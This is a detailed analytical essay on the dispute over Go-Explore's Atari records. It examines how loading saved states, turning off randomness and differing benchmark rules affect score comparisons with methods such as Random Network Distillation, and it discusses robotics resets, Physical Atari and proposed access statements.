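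OmniReset departs furthest from ordinary play, because neither a person nor the robot has to reach its starting states first. A program places the object on the table, in the air or partly inserted at the goal, and puts the gripper near the object or around it. The program then checks for collisions and runs the simulator for a few steps to discard physically impossible states, such as a gripper that overlaps the table. The comparison in the results table is uneven, because the camera-based student learned from 80,000 simulated runs while the method it was compared with had 100 real demonstrations. The result therefore reflects the value of easily generated simulated data as well as that of resets.

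OmniReset also shows that privileged information can hinder training. On the peg task in simulation, the policy that knew the exact position of every object succeeded 95% of the time, but the student that learned from it using camera images succeeded only 55% of the time. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) reports 98% for a student on the same task whose teacher relied less on facts that the student could not see. That teacher saw a cloud of points on the objects' surfaces instead of their exact positions and orientations, and the training no longer depended on differences in orientation that a camera could not detect.

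OmniReset's student inserted the drawer in 84% of simulated attempts but only 15% of real ones, which shows why these researchers test on hardware. Testing on a physical robot reveals when a policy depends on peculiarities of its simulator, however the policy was trained. Researchers normally train and test Atari agents in the same emulator, so they have to rely on randomness added to the test to reveal that kind of dependence.

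## The case that simulator access changes the problem being solved

A researcher can accept the whole argument from robotics and still reject Go-Explore's record. Montezuma's Revenge became a benchmark because its rewards are hard to reach, and an agent that can reload any place it has already been can reach them much more easily. Critics made this objection in online discussion after the November 2018 announcement. Three of Go-Explore's creators, Joost Huizinga, Adrien Ecoffet and Jeff Clune, replied there and conceded more than they had in the announcement.

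### The difficulty that loading a state removes

An ordinary agent that fails at a hard jump has to play its way back before it can try again. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with an imaginary player, Alice, who attempts a tricky maneuver to reach a suspected secret room. If the game ends, her real loss is the time it takes to play through it again from the beginning. Loading a saved state removes that loss, and the agent never has to play well enough to get through the earlier rooms twice.

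Critics concluded that Go-Explore had solved an easier game by search and then trained a network to imitate the solution. In their view, the hard part of reinforcement learning is finding the first good policy, and researchers already knew that imitation worked. Salimans and Chen, whose algorithm Go-Explore adapted for its second phase, lend this some support when they write that an agent needs much less exploration if it starts from the states in a demonstration.

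Turning off the game's randomness during training also makes exploration easier. Burda and colleagues trained all their agents with sticky actions, including one they rewarded for reaching situations where it could not predict the next frame. That agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the randomness from sticky actions kept it from predicting whether its next step would carry it across the boundary. It averaged 400 points, against 8,152 for their own method. In a deterministic game, the crossing would have become predictable and the bonus would have faded.

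One critic gave poker as an extreme example. If a program always trains with the same random seed, the same cards come up every time, and a search can memorize which hands win without learning to play. Huizinga agreed that Go-Explore could find routes to states that no policy could reliably reach again. He suggested that running the search with several seeds might help, but said poker was not a good domain for the method.

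Huizinga agreed with the main criticism, that Go-Explore first solves an easier version of the problem, and said this was one of the ideas the team wanted to put forward. Even if making a simulator deterministic is a cheat, Huizinga argued, almost every simulator allows it. Huizinga accepted that the method resembles an exhaustive search, but pointed out that nobody could search every combination of player, hazards and items. Go-Explore makes the search feasible by grouping states into cells. To Huizinga's knowledge, nobody had solved even the easier version before.

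Planners could do better than the zeros Ecoffet cited from earlier planners with emulator access. One participant in the discussion pointed out that a general-purpose planner had scored 540 in 2015, and that the participant's own bachelor's thesis had raised this to 14,900 in 2016 with a few game-specific rules. One rule stopped the search from exploring the same position in a room twice. Another penalized opening certain doors, because the planner had been wasting its keys. According to the participant, 14,900 was the highest score possible without finishing the first level.

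That is more than the best agents without emulator access averaged two years later, which suggests how much the access helps. The comparison is imperfect because the planner had hand-written rules and produced no policy that could play by itself. The planner also never finished the first level, so it doesn't contradict Huizinga's statement.

The critics were less convincing when they treated the second phase as a formality. On Pitfall, Lehman and colleagues found routes worth more than 60,000 points in the search, but they could reliably train networks only on routes worth about 21,000. They suspected that the longer routes failed because Pitfall has rooms that look identical but require different actions.

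In the second phase, the network learns from the game's score and may depart from the recording, so this phase is not pure imitation. One network trained on a Pitfall recording that scored 22,505 points later scored 64,616 in its best game. Even so, the recordings meant that these networks could skip most of the exploration, which researchers had been using the two games to measure.

### A record claim that stated its conditions

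A month before Go-Explore, Burda and colleagues had shown how to claim a record on Montezuma's Revenge without leaving the access conditions open. Their method, Random Network Distillation, uses two neural networks to measure how unfamiliar a frame is. The first has random weights that never change, and it turns each frame *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*). The second learns to predict those numbers from the frames that the agent has seen. The agent's bonus is the squared prediction error,

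*i* = ‖*f̂*(*x*) − *f*(*x*)‖²

where *f̂*(*x*) is the prediction. The error is small for frames like those the second network has trained on and large for new ones, so the bonus draws the agent toward unfamiliar places. The agent then learns from the game's reward plus this bonus. Because *f* is fixed, its output for a given frame involves no chance, and the agent does not get stuck at the boundary between two rooms.

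In the standard experiment, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 3,700 for the best earlier method of the same kind. In a larger experiment, with 1,024 copies of the game running at once, the average was 10,070. Both scores were far below the 74,500 that OpenAI had announced in July for Salimans and Chen's agent.

Burda and colleagues could still claim a record because they specified its conditions. To the best of their knowledge, theirs was the first method to beat average human performance on the game "without using demonstrations or having access to the underlying state of the game". They grouped earlier progress by whether it had relied on human demonstrations, special access to the emulator's state, or both. They put Salimans and Chen's result, from the same company, in the group that used both, and a 2018 paper co-written by Clune in the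 group with emulator access. At least one of Go-Explore's creators had therefore already had work classified this way.

OpenAI kept the conditions in its public announcement of the method. It also wrote that since 2016, significant improvements in the game's score had come only from demonstrations or emulator access. In a footnote, it acknowledged another paper, then under anonymous review, whose method also exceeded human performance, though by a smaller margin.

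### Who has to prove what

Go-Explore's critics wanted the same care from Uber. One of them argued that anyone who claims the best result on a task has to achieve it under the restrictions everyone else followed. Other researchers do not have to assume that the method would have worked under those restrictions, and a later success would not make the original claim correct.

Huizinga replied that researchers often study a problem under different assumptions, and that Go-Explore claimed the best result for the case where a deterministic version of the game is available during training. He argued that it was fair to compare Go-Explore with methods that didn't use one, because those methods could also be used in that case and had the highest previous scores.

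This reasoning is sound, but it works in only one direction. Let *A* be the set of methods that learn through ordinary play and *B* the set of methods that may also load states and turn off randomness. Every method in *A* is also allowed in *B*, so

best score in *B* ≥ best score in *A*

and a method has to beat the best of *A* to hold the record in *B*. Go-Explore did that. A record in *B* does not establish anything about a method's rank in *A*, however, and the original announcement did not tell its readers that there were two categories. Lehman and colleagues drew the distinction only in their update a week later.

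Lehman and colleagues had announced that no earlier learning algorithm had scored above zero on Pitfall without human demonstrations, and readers pointed them to two papers with higher scores. They kept their claim, arguing that both papers appeared to have tested in a purely deterministic game, while the classic benchmark required at least random no-ops in the test. That rule is reasonable, but it means they excluded rival scores because of a difference in test conditions while asking critics to overlook a difference in training conditions on Montezuma's Revenge.

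### Whether the agent could have managed without loading states

The shortcut argument assumes that a network could learn to return to a saved state by playing, but one critic questioned this assumption. New states matter most to an exploring agent, and it has seen each of them only once or a few times. A network normally needs many examples before it can reach a goal reliably, so learning to return to these states might take an enormous amount of extra play.

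Another critic assumed that Go-Explore would need a separate network for every cell, which would be impractical. Ecoffet answered that a single network could take the target cell as an input. This removes the need to store thousands of networks, but the single network would still need training.

The amount of practice required was hard to guess because it depends on how many runs the network needs for each cell. As a rough example, suppose the archive holds 10,000 cells, the average route to a cell takes 300 decisions, and the network needs 100 practice runs per cell. At four game frames per decision, practice takes 1.2 billion frames, as many as one of Go-Explore's entire searches without domain knowledge. The total falls to a tenth of that if skills carry over from one cell to the next and 10 runs are enough, but rises to ten times as many frames as the search if each cell needs 1,000 runs.

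Replaying recorded button presses instead of restoring saved states requires no learning, but it would have used many more game frames. Lehman and colleagues reported a 45-fold saving for the first level. If that ratio applied to game frames over a whole search, 1.2 billion frames would become 54 billion, compared with 16 billion in the largest Random Network Distillation experiment. Some critics considered low data use the main purpose of exploration research, and by that standard Go-Explore's advantage could have disappeared without saved states.

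Huizinga was optimistic that a version of Go-Explore could handle randomness throughout training, but called this a separate question for future work. The team had built one by 2021, using cells defined with domain knowledge. The critics were right that Uber had not shown this in 2018, but the doubts about whether it could be done turned out to be too strong.

### Scores from different conditions on one chart

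Some of the sharpest complaints were about the announcement's charts, which plotted Go-Explore against "other RL algorithms". One critic objected that Go-Explore was not a reinforcement learning algorithm in the usual sense. By a common definition, a reinforcement learning algorithm does not have access to the exact rules by which the environment changes. AlphaGo does have access to them, but in Go they amount to the rules of the game. An Atari agent that can save a state and try different continuations from it has an exact model that other agents lack.

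Clune replied that the comparison was fair because researchers had already tried to exploit the emulator and had failed on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. He said the methods on the chart were the best anyone had produced by any means, and the size of the improvement was worth pointing out to readers. The critic answered that if researchers had thought it legitimate to use the emulator this way, they would have put more effort into it and the scores to beat would have been higher. This is plausible, since the student's planner scored 14,900 points with a few hand-written rules.

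Lehman and colleagues did separate one kind of help on their charts. Red dots identified algorithms that had learned from a human demonstration. Their captions do not mention a corresponding mark for emulator access. With the conditions written out, the main results of 2018 look like this:

| Result on Montezuma's Revenge | Score | Human demonstration | Loads saved states in training | Randomness added to the game |
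|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation, largest experiment, Burda and colleagues | 10,070 | No | No | Sticky actions throughout |
| Single demonstration, Salimans and Chen | 74,500 | Yes | Yes | None |
| Go-Explore without domain knowledge, Lehman and colleagues | 35,410 | No | Yes | None in the search, random no-ops afterward |
| Go-Explore with domain knowledge, Lehman and colleagues | 469,209 | No | Yes | None in the search, random no-ops afterward |

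Of these methods, only the two versions of Go-Explore worked under the same conditions as each other, and those differ in what people told the program about the game. The difference between 10,070 and 35,410 therefore combines the effects of a better search method, loading states, and less randomness, and a ranking by score alone cannot separate them.

The critic who complained about the charts would have had few objections if Uber had presented Go-Explore as a planning algorithm followed by a learning phase. Much of the disagreement was about the label, and an extra column in the table would have settled it.

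### Learning where nothing can be rewound

Some of the critics had a different goal from Uber's. One of them saw the field dividing into researchers who want to solve practical problems and will use whatever a simulator offers, and researchers who want to understand how an agent can learn as people do, with little experience and few assumptions about its world. For the second group, Montezuma's Revenge is useful only as long as solving it requires that kind of learning.

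By that standard, Random Network Distillation also benefits a good deal from simulation. Its standard experiment used 1.97 billion game frames, just over a year of continuous play on one console, and its largest used about eight and a half years' worth. An emulator can run faster than real time and pause while the agent chooses an action, which a physical machine can't do. This isn't privileged access, since the agent only plays ordinary episodes.

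The alternative is to train on the physical machine from the start. In the strictest version, called reset-free or autonomous reinforcement learning, nobody puts the robot or its objects back after a failed attempt, so the agent has to learn how to get back to a useful position as well as how to do the task.

In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) describe learning directly on robots as less common than training in simulation or from human recordings. Their examples date back to a 1992 experiment with a ball on a beam and include one from 2023 in which a robot learned to walk in 20 minutes. Learning directly on a robot requires no simulator, and the policy runs on the same machine it was trained on.

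A project from Keen Technologies, an AI company founded by *Doom* programmer John Carmack, brings this approach to Atari games. *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a summary of a talk by Carmack from the Canadian AI institute Amii, reports the complaint behind the project: AI research has become too comfortable with "turn-based" simulations, in which the world stands still until the agent acts.

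In Physical Atari, a camera films a small screen, a desktop computer chooses an action, and three motors move an unmodified Atari joystick. The game keeps running at 60 frames a second while this happens. The delay between something appearing on the screen and the joystick responding is about 165 milliseconds, or about ten frames, not counting the time the neural network needs to choose an action.

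The Arcade Learning Environment still runs the games, on a small separate computer behind the screen. That computer also displays coded markers beside the picture so the camera can read whether the agent's latest reward was 1, 0 or −1. The agent cannot load a saved state, because the joystick is its only way to affect the game. A finished game can start over, so the setup is not strictly reset-free, but nobody has to reposition anything between attempts.

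Javed and colleagues trained agents on Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo. They did at least four runs per game, each lasting about five and a half hours. The agents improved on all six games, with similar results from run to run. Altogether the experiments took about 145 hours, and nobody had to intervene.

The team then moved policies with six hours of training to a second robot of the same design, where they did worse on every game. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. In a further test on two games, the agents recovered some of their performance when they continued learning on the new robot. Javed and colleagues point out that if two copies of the same robot differ enough to matter, a simulator may well differ more. But the transferred policies had also learned on hardware, so physical training does not guarantee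 a policy that copes with small changes.

These experiments do not yet address the problem that started the dispute. Burda and colleagues list several hard-exploration games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, and none of the six games is among them. Five and a half hours is only about 1.2 million game frames, less than a thousandth of what Random Network Distillation used in its standard experiment. To learn to explore Montezuma's Revenge on this equipment in a reasonable time, an agent would need to be far more efficient than any of the 2018 methods.

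The equipment could also test the defenders' position that only the finished policy matters. Javed and colleagues suggest taking policies trained in simulation for hundreds of millions of frames and running them on the physical system. A Go-Explore network would be a natural candidate.

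## What the benchmark rules allowed

Go-Explore's critics wanted Uber to follow the same restrictions as everyone else, some written and others only customary. In November 2018, the main texts guiding research on the Atari games were the paper that introduced the benchmark and a set of recommendations from 2017. Neither prohibits loading saved states during training, but the recommendations do call for randomness during training, and Go-Explore's search ran without any.

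### Saving and restoring in the original paper

*The Arcade Learning Environment* presents the save and restore commands as an ordinary part of the software. Their stated purpose is to let researchers use the emulator as a generative model to study planning and model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent relies on a model of its environment. The description does not limit the commands to particular kinds of agent.

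The only restriction is in the definition of the experiments, which treat reinforcement learning and planning as separate problems. In reinforcement learning, the agent "does not have access to a model of the game dynamics", while a planner can use the emulator as its model.

The benchmark also tested the two groups differently. Each learner played 5,000 training episodes and then 500 test episodes with learning switched off. The planners had no training and played ten episodes of each game. They took about 15 seconds to choose each move, so a five-minute game took about 15 hours.

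One table lists the planners' scores beside those of the best learner, for reference and in labelled columns. On the game Asterix, the planner UCT scored 290,700 and the best learner scored 987. The planners beat all the learners and simple baselines on 49 of the 55 games. Montezuma's Revenge was one of the six exceptions.

By this definition, Go-Explore's search is not reinforcement learning, which supports the critics who wanted Uber to call it planning. But the definition describes a type of experiment and sets no conditions for claiming a record. It also doesn't cover a method that searches the emulator first and then trains a network to play without it. Bandres and colleagues say that learning happens in advance and produces a controller that needs no lookahead, while planning happens during play. By their definition, Go-Explore's finished network is a product of learning, even though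 the search that trained it had an exact model of the game.

The original experiments also allowed other kinds of help beyond the screen and a joystick, though none of it gave the learners a model of the game. One of the five learners read the console's memory instead of the screen, and its scores appeared alongside the others. Three of the others removed the background from the picture, using an image computed in advance. The frames for that image came from runs that followed a recording of human play for a while and then continued with random actions.

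### The recommendations of 2017

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues surveyed how researchers were using the benchmark. Three of them had also worked on the original paper. They found that researchers often directly compared scores from different test conditions, and proposed a common standard. Researchers often date the proposal to 2018, when it appeared in a journal.

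The table sets their main recommendations against what Go-Explore did on Montezuma's Revenge in the 2019 paper.

| Recommendation | Where it applies | Go-Explore in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Use sticky actions | Training and testing | Used in network training and testing, but not in the search |
| End an episode only when the game is over | Training and testing | The search stopped when the explorer lost a life |
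| Choose an algorithm's settings on a few games and test it on the rest | Tuning | Chose settings separately for each game |
| Measure training in frames, including skipped ones | Training | Followed |
| Report the average score of the last training episodes | Training, with no separate test | Reported a separate test of the best network |
| None on loading saved states | – | Loaded them in both phases |

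Machado and colleagues recommend adding randomness through sticky actions, which they call "a standard training and evaluation protocol". They describe the older method, random no-ops at the start of a game, as something researchers do when evaluating an agent. Moving to sticky actions therefore made the randomness stronger and extended it to training. Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions because a game is still deterministic after the opening no-ops, and because a program that memorized button presses did badly once sticky actions were on.

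The recommendation on reporting scores is even harder to reconcile with Go-Explore, because it calls for measuring performance during training instead of in a separate test. In their experiments, Machado and colleagues averaged an agent's scores over the last 100 episodes before it reached 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so the agent had to play well while it was still learning.

They had also considered using a separate test, which would let an agent spend its whole training period exploring and scoring badly, then switch to playing for points when the test began. They called this an interesting problem but said that a reinforcement learning agent is normally expected to keep improving with experience. The agent they described is close to Go-Explore, which was announced a year later. In December 2018, Lehman and colleagues wrote that few people had thought hard about whether a learning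 algorithm should have to handle randomness during training. That may well have been true, but the earlier recommendations already included a position on the question.

The main text gives no rule on using saved states in training. The closest passage is in the background section, which explains that an episode begins by resetting the game to its initial configuration. An attempt that begins on the rope in the first room is not an episode by that definition, but the passage describes normal practice and is not a recommendation. Machado and colleagues were writing about what they call the typical reinforcement learning setting, and they mention the emulator's exact model only when they survey planners. They probably saw no need to rule out something that learning agents did not usually do.

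A program could meet every recommendation in the table while skipping much of the exploration. Suppose it keeps sticky actions on throughout training but starts most of its episodes from saved states. If it plays only from the normal start toward the end, as the backward algorithm does in its final stage, its last 100 episodes would be ordinary ones.

Researchers had already started agents from chosen states on this benchmark. Some used random points in recorded human games to check that agents could cope with unfamiliar situations. Machado and colleagues objected that scores from different starting points are not comparable. For example, a full game of Pong is worth up to 21 points, but an agent that starts late in the game can't reach that total. They did not say that loading the state was improper.

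### What other researchers were doing in 2018

Lehman and colleagues said they had missed the shift to sticky actions. They said random no-ops had been the convention since at least 2015 and that sticky actions were proposed in 2017.

There is good evidence for the convention. *Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) compared the published settings of DQN, DeepMind's influential 2015 Atari agent, with those of three successors, C51, Rainbow and IQN. None of the four used sticky actions, and all ended training episodes when the player lost a life. Two of the four agents' papers came out in 2018, after the recommendations. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) cite 15 papers that relied on no-ops.

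But researchers were already starting to adopt sticky actions. Castro and colleagues made them the default in Dopamine, their software for reinforcement learning research. More importantly, Random Network Distillation had used sticky actions to set the record that Uber claimed to have beaten. The Uber team could easily have missed a recommendation that many prominent papers did not follow, but it is harder to excuse missing the test conditions of the score they compared theirs with.

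These settings can change which algorithm performs best. Castro and colleagues found that on Seaquest, C51 was far ahead of the other three agents under the published settings, but IQN led from early in training under Dopamine's defaults. The defaults differed from the published settings in several ways, so sticky actions may not be the only cause.

### The proposal for two benchmarks

Lehman and colleagues responded to the criticism by proposing two versions of the benchmark, one requiring randomness only in testing and the other requiring it in training as well. They claimed the record only for the first.

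Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge in the 2019 paper that most of the algorithms they compared with Go-Explore had to handle randomness throughout training, which Go-Explore did not. Those algorithms therefore achieved their scores under a harder condition than the category required.

The proposal would have made the original headline clearer, but it sorts methods by randomness, and critics were also objecting to saved states. These are separate issues, since a search could load saved states with sticky actions on, as Go-Explore's second phase does. That search would satisfy a rule that only required randomness in training, but it would never have to find its way back to a distant room.

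Ecoffet and colleagues say that algorithms for the harder kind of problem cannot exploit determinism or resets, but they mention only randomness when they define the two benchmarks. A complete set of rules would need four categories.

| | Training may load saved states | Training uses ordinary episodes only |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomness required only in the test** | Go-Explore in 2018 and 2019 | A search that replays button presses, followed by ordinary imitation learning |
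| **Randomness required throughout** | A search that loads states with sticky actions on | Random Network Distillation, and the 2021 version of Go-Explore that returns to cells by playing |

### How the newer standard excluded rival results

By 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues, who developed Go-Explore, were applying the newer standard to other people's work. They took the previous best score on each game from seven papers covering 23 algorithms and variants. They excluded any work tested only with no-ops, a method they now called deprecated, and cited the recommendations of Machado and colleagues as the community's guidelines.

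Test conditions affected what Ecoffet and colleagues could claim for Go-Explore. They listed the previous best score on Pitfall as 0, although a footnote acknowledges that some algorithms had scored points there without sticky actions. They also claimed to have solved all the Atari games on which earlier algorithms had not beaten average human performance. Agent57 had just beaten average human performance on every game in the set, but they discounted that result because its test conditions were "easier, mostly deterministic". They added that Go-Explore had reached the milestone at effectively the same time and scored higher than Agent57 on most of the games they tested.

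Excluding scores from an easier test is reasonable, and the paper explains the rule openly. The same rule would exclude the scores of 35,410 and 469,209 that Uber announced in November 2018, because they came from a test that used only no-ops.

Ecoffet and colleagues applied only part of the standard to their own method. The recommendations call for sticky actions in both training and testing, but the notes to the 2021 settings show that the exploration phase did not use them. This was consistent with the team's earlier view that only randomness in the test matters, and the team wrote of evaluating agents by community standards. Still, a reader who saw only that phrase could assume that the method had met the whole standard. The version that returns to cells by playing came closer to meeting it.

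### A stricter protocol in 2019

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, tried to close the remaining gaps with a protocol called SABER. It fixes these conditions:

- The game uses sticky actions with probability 0.25.
- The agent gets no signal when it loses a life.
- All 18 joystick actions are available, even in games that need fewer.
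- A game has no practical time limit, but it stops after five minutes without a reward.
- Every game begins from the same starting state, with a different random seed.

The time limit had caused trouble because some researchers stopped games after five minutes and others after 30. In an easy game where the agent never dies, the longer limit alone can raise the score sixfold.

Toromanoff and colleagues require the same procedures in training and testing. They mention the debate that Go-Explore had started and its proposal for two benchmarks, but choose a single set of conditions because this is "more in line with realistic tasks". The Go-Explore team had used realistic tasks to argue the opposite, and their case is stronger here because robotics researchers routinely train under conditions that differ from those in the final test. SABER's purpose of comparing general learning algorithms is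 a better justification, since a comparison is easier to interpret when every algorithm has trained under the same conditions.

The requirement for a single starting state is closer to a ban on saved states than anything in the two earlier texts. If read literally and applied to training, it rules out both phases of Go-Explore. But Toromanoff and colleagues list the starting state together with the random seed, so they may have been thinking only of replacing no-ops and starting points from human games, not of saved states.

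They also retrained Rainbow to measure how much the conditions matter. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the human world record 100%, Rainbow's published scores had a median of 4.20% across the games. Under the recommendations of Machado and colleagues, the median fell to 2.61%. The 1.59-point drop is almost as large as the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both train under the same procedures, so ignoring the conditions could hide, or appear to create, about three years of progress.

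SABER appeared the year after Uber's announcement, so Go-Explore could not have broken its rules. SABER did affect how its creators described the field. Toromanoff and colleagues wrote in 2019 that general algorithms had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge. Researchers also differed in how they followed the recommendations SABER built on. Castro and colleagues adopted sticky actions but let agents use only the joystick actions each game needs, while the Go-Explore team left sticky actions out of its search.

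### Competitions that specify access

Competition organizers had long told entrants what information their programs would receive. *The Arcade Learning Environment* contrasts the Atari benchmark with several contests. Programs in the General Game Playing competition receive a formal description of the game's rules. Those in the Reinforcement Learning competition typically receive high-level facts about the situation, such as a list of objects in a Mario game, instead of raw images.

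The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, separates its entrants by access to a forward model, a simulator that shows what would happen after a given action. In the planning tracks, a program receives the current state of the game and the forward model, and has limited time to choose each move, according to *Shallow decision-making analysis in General Video Game Playing* (2018). In the learning track, programs have no forward model and must learn by trial and error. *Ludii as a Competition Platform* (2019) adds that during the competition, programs never see the files that define the games.

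The learning track ran in 2017 and 2018. According to *General Video Game AI* (2018), each program had five minutes to learn the first three levels of a game. The restriction therefore covered training as well as the final test. The winner used a naive version of Q-learning, a long-established learning algorithm.

The organizers still compared the two kinds of program. They listed a planner called OLETS beside the 2018 learning entries and stated that it had access to the forward model, so readers could compare the learners with it without mistaking its score for a learning result. A sample DQN agent beat OLETS on one level.

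Go-Explore would not fit well in either kind of track. Its search needs a simulator, which the learning track forbids. Its successful runs without domain knowledge took an average of 10.8 hours to solve the first level, so it could not run between moves in a planning track. A competition for methods like Go-Explore would need a third track, with a simulator available in training but not in the test.

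The General Video Game AI organizers can enforce their rules because entrants submit programs and the organizers decide what those programs receive. Atari researchers run the emulator on their own machines, where the save and restore commands are always available, so readers have to rely on what the researchers report about using them.

### An access statement for Go-Explore

A short access statement would let readers decide which scores are comparable. It should cover each stage separately, because a method can use a kind of access in training but not in the test. The statement below is for the 2019 result of 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, based on details that Ecoffet and colleagues published.

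| Item | Search | Network training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the program observes | A shrunken image of the screen | The screen | The screen |
| Reads the console's memory | No | No | No |
| Loads saved states | Yes, before each burst of exploration | Yes, from ten recordings made by the search | No |
| Starting points | The normal start and states already reached | States from the recordings, then the normal start | The normal start |
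| Randomness in the game | None | Sticky actions, plus no-ops when starting from the beginning | Sticky actions and no-ops |
| Human demonstrations | None | None | None |
| Game frames | 1.2 billion per search | 4.35 billion on average | Up to 400,000 per game |

The table omits two forms of human help that a note should mention: tuning the shrunken image to this game, and using the level number to discard recordings of the treasure room bug.

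The frame count should include every search that contributed to the result. Each network learned from ten successful recordings, and only 57 of 100 searches solved the first level. Ten successes would take about 17.5 searches on average, or 21 billion game frames at 1.2 billion per search. That is almost five times the number of frames used to train the network, although a single search uses far fewer frames than the training.

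The statement should also estimate what the method would need without its special access. Successful searches took an average of 640 million frames to solve the first level. Ecoffet and colleagues calculate that replaying button presses instead of loading saved states would have raised the average to 33 billion.

The researchers tested between 10 and 50 saved versions of the network from each training run, then retested the best one so that a lucky first test would not inflate the reported score. Each test included at least five games for every number of no-ops from 0 to 30, or at least 155 games in all.

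For the version with domain knowledge, the first row would list the explorer's position, room, level and keys, which the search used. Ecoffet and colleagues took these facts from the screen rather than the console's memory, partly because the memory might contain information that a player cannot see.

A headline or chart caption could use a shorter version: "43,763 points from screen images, tested with sticky actions and no-ops, after training that loaded saved states and searched a deterministic copy of the game."

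## How much an agent gains by returning to saved states

If loading a saved state only reduces computation, an agent that can't do it should reach the same places more slowly. The size of the slowdown depends on what the agent does instead, and the alternatives are easy to count in a simple puzzle.

### A combination lock

In a hypothetical task, a lock opens after an agent takes 100 correct actions in a row. At each step, the agent chooses from four actions. One is correct, and the other three end the attempt.

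An agent that acts at random from the beginning needs about 4¹⁰⁰ attempts, or 1.6 × 10⁶⁰. If it can save its position after every correct action and resume from there, it needs at most four tries per step, or 400 actions in all. An agent that cannot save can still write down the correct actions it has found and replay them before each new try. A try at step *k* then costs *k* actions, so the worst case is

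4 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 20,200 actions.

Nearly all of the gain comes from remembering the route and returning to its end before trying anything new. This avoids exponential exploration time and requires no special access to the lock. Restoring a saved state then reduces the time by a further factor of about 50. For a lock with *N* steps, the factor is (*N* + 1) / 2, so it grows with the length of the route.

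Krishnamurthy and colleagues likewise point out that an agent limited to ordinary episodes can solve the textbook version of this lock quickly if it recognizes states it has seen before and tries a new action each time it returns to one.

Replaying earlier actions to return to a state works only if the lock is deterministic. An agent with saved states can load its most recent save even if the lock sometimes jams at random.

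### Frame counts with and without restoring

Go-Explore searched in a deterministic game, so it could have returned to states by replaying actions instead of restoring saved states. Ecoffet and colleagues calculated in 2019 how many game frames that would have taken. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their averages.

| Goal | Frames with restoring | Estimated frames with replay | Ratio |
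|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, level 1, with domain knowledge | 58 million | 1.5 billion | 26 |
| Level 3, with domain knowledge | 173 million | 12 billion | 69 |
| Level 7, with domain knowledge | 432 million | 75 billion | 174 |
| Level 1, without domain knowledge | 640 million | 33 billion | 52 |
| Pitfall, 47,534 points, with domain knowledge | 794 million | 100.8 billion | 127 |

As with the lock, the ratio grows as the search gets deeper into the game. A burst of exploration lasts at most 400 frames, which is less than seven seconds of play. A ratio of 52 therefore means that the average trip back to a cell, made by repeating known button presses, would have taken up to about 20,000 frames, or between five and six minutes.

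Nobody ran the search using replay. The estimates assume that a search using replay would have picked the same cells and explored from them for just as long. Because each return by replay takes a lot of computation, a search designed for it would probably explore for longer after each one, so it might need less computation than estimated. The estimates also leave out the second phase of Go-Explore, which loads saved states too.

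For Go-Explore without domain knowledge, replaying actions instead of restoring saved states would have lengthened a successful search from 10.8 hours to about 23 days on the same machine. A research group could wait that long for one search, but the searches behind each network used about 21 billion frames even with restoring. Replay would have multiplied that by 52, to about a trillion frames, roughly 50 times the largest budget of the standard algorithms Go-Explore was compared with.

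The version with domain knowledge would have been easier to run without saved states. All its searches finished level 3, so ten recordings would have taken about 120 billion frames with replay, compared with 1.7 billion with restoring. Running 120 billion frames would take a lot of computation, but it is conceivable.

The defenders were right that loading a state is a shortcut in a deterministic game, but without it the team could hardly have produced the result that used no domain knowledge.

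### Returning by playing

Policy-based Go-Explore, the 2021 version, returns to cells by playing the game instead of restoring saved states, and it did not rely on a deterministic game. It is the most direct test of how much of Go-Explore's performance remains without restoring.

The network receives a target cell and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the next cell on the stored route there, and 3 for reaching the last one. It can skip ahead, because any of the next ten cells on the route counts. If it takes too long, the program gradually makes its actions more random until it gets unstuck. Most copies of the game play normally, but 16 out of 256 replay stored routes so that the network can learn from successes that are still rare.

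After a return, the program explores with random actions half the time. The other half, it gives the network new targets, usually cells from the archive but sometimes a cell next to the explorer's current position, which may not be in the archive yet. The program finds about twice as many new cells on the trips back as it does by acting randomly afterward. In the lock, replayed actions find nothing new, so the lock overstates what a learning agent loses when it stops restoring saved states.

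Ecoffet and colleagues trained this version for 12 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 10 billion on Pitfall, and the scores were still rising when training ended. The version that restored states and used domain knowledge used more frames in total. Its ten searches took a billion frames each, and its second phase then ran for 10 billion frames on Montezuma's Revenge and 15 billion on Pitfall.

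| 2021 version, with domain knowledge | Total frames, Montezuma's Revenge | Score | Total frames, Pitfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restores saved states | 20 billion | 1,731,645 | 25 billion | 102,571 |
| Returns by playing | 12 billion | 97,728 | 10 billion | 20,093 |

Restoring saved states therefore greatly reduced the number of frames needed for the search, but not the total. A billion frames of search were enough to finish level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge and find all 255 rooms of Pitfall, but training a network to play the recorded routes then used most of the frames saved. Policy-based Go-Explore doesn't need that second phase because it already has a trained network when exploration ends.

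The table does not show how much of the difference in scores is due to restoring saved states, because the two versions also explored differently, trained their networks differently and divided the screen into cells of different sizes. The 2021 paper does not include an experiment that changes only the method of return.

The team also did not test policy-based Go-Explore on other games or with cells made from shrunken images. Its network needs the hand-defined cells as targets, so even the finished player apparently depends on the hand-written program that locates the explorer. The policy-based version avoids restoring saved states, but it relies more heavily on hand-written code than the restoring version, whose network plays from the screen alone.

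A second team had already developed a similar method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL). It also keeps an archive and returns to its entries by playing, and it uses domain knowledge to group states. DTSIL's final scores, after 3.2 billion frames, were about 18,000 points lower on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 lower on Pitfall than policy-based Go-Explore's after the same number of frames. DTSIL's task was also easier because its games did not use sticky actions. Still, the two teams independently got an archive to work on these games without restoring saved states.

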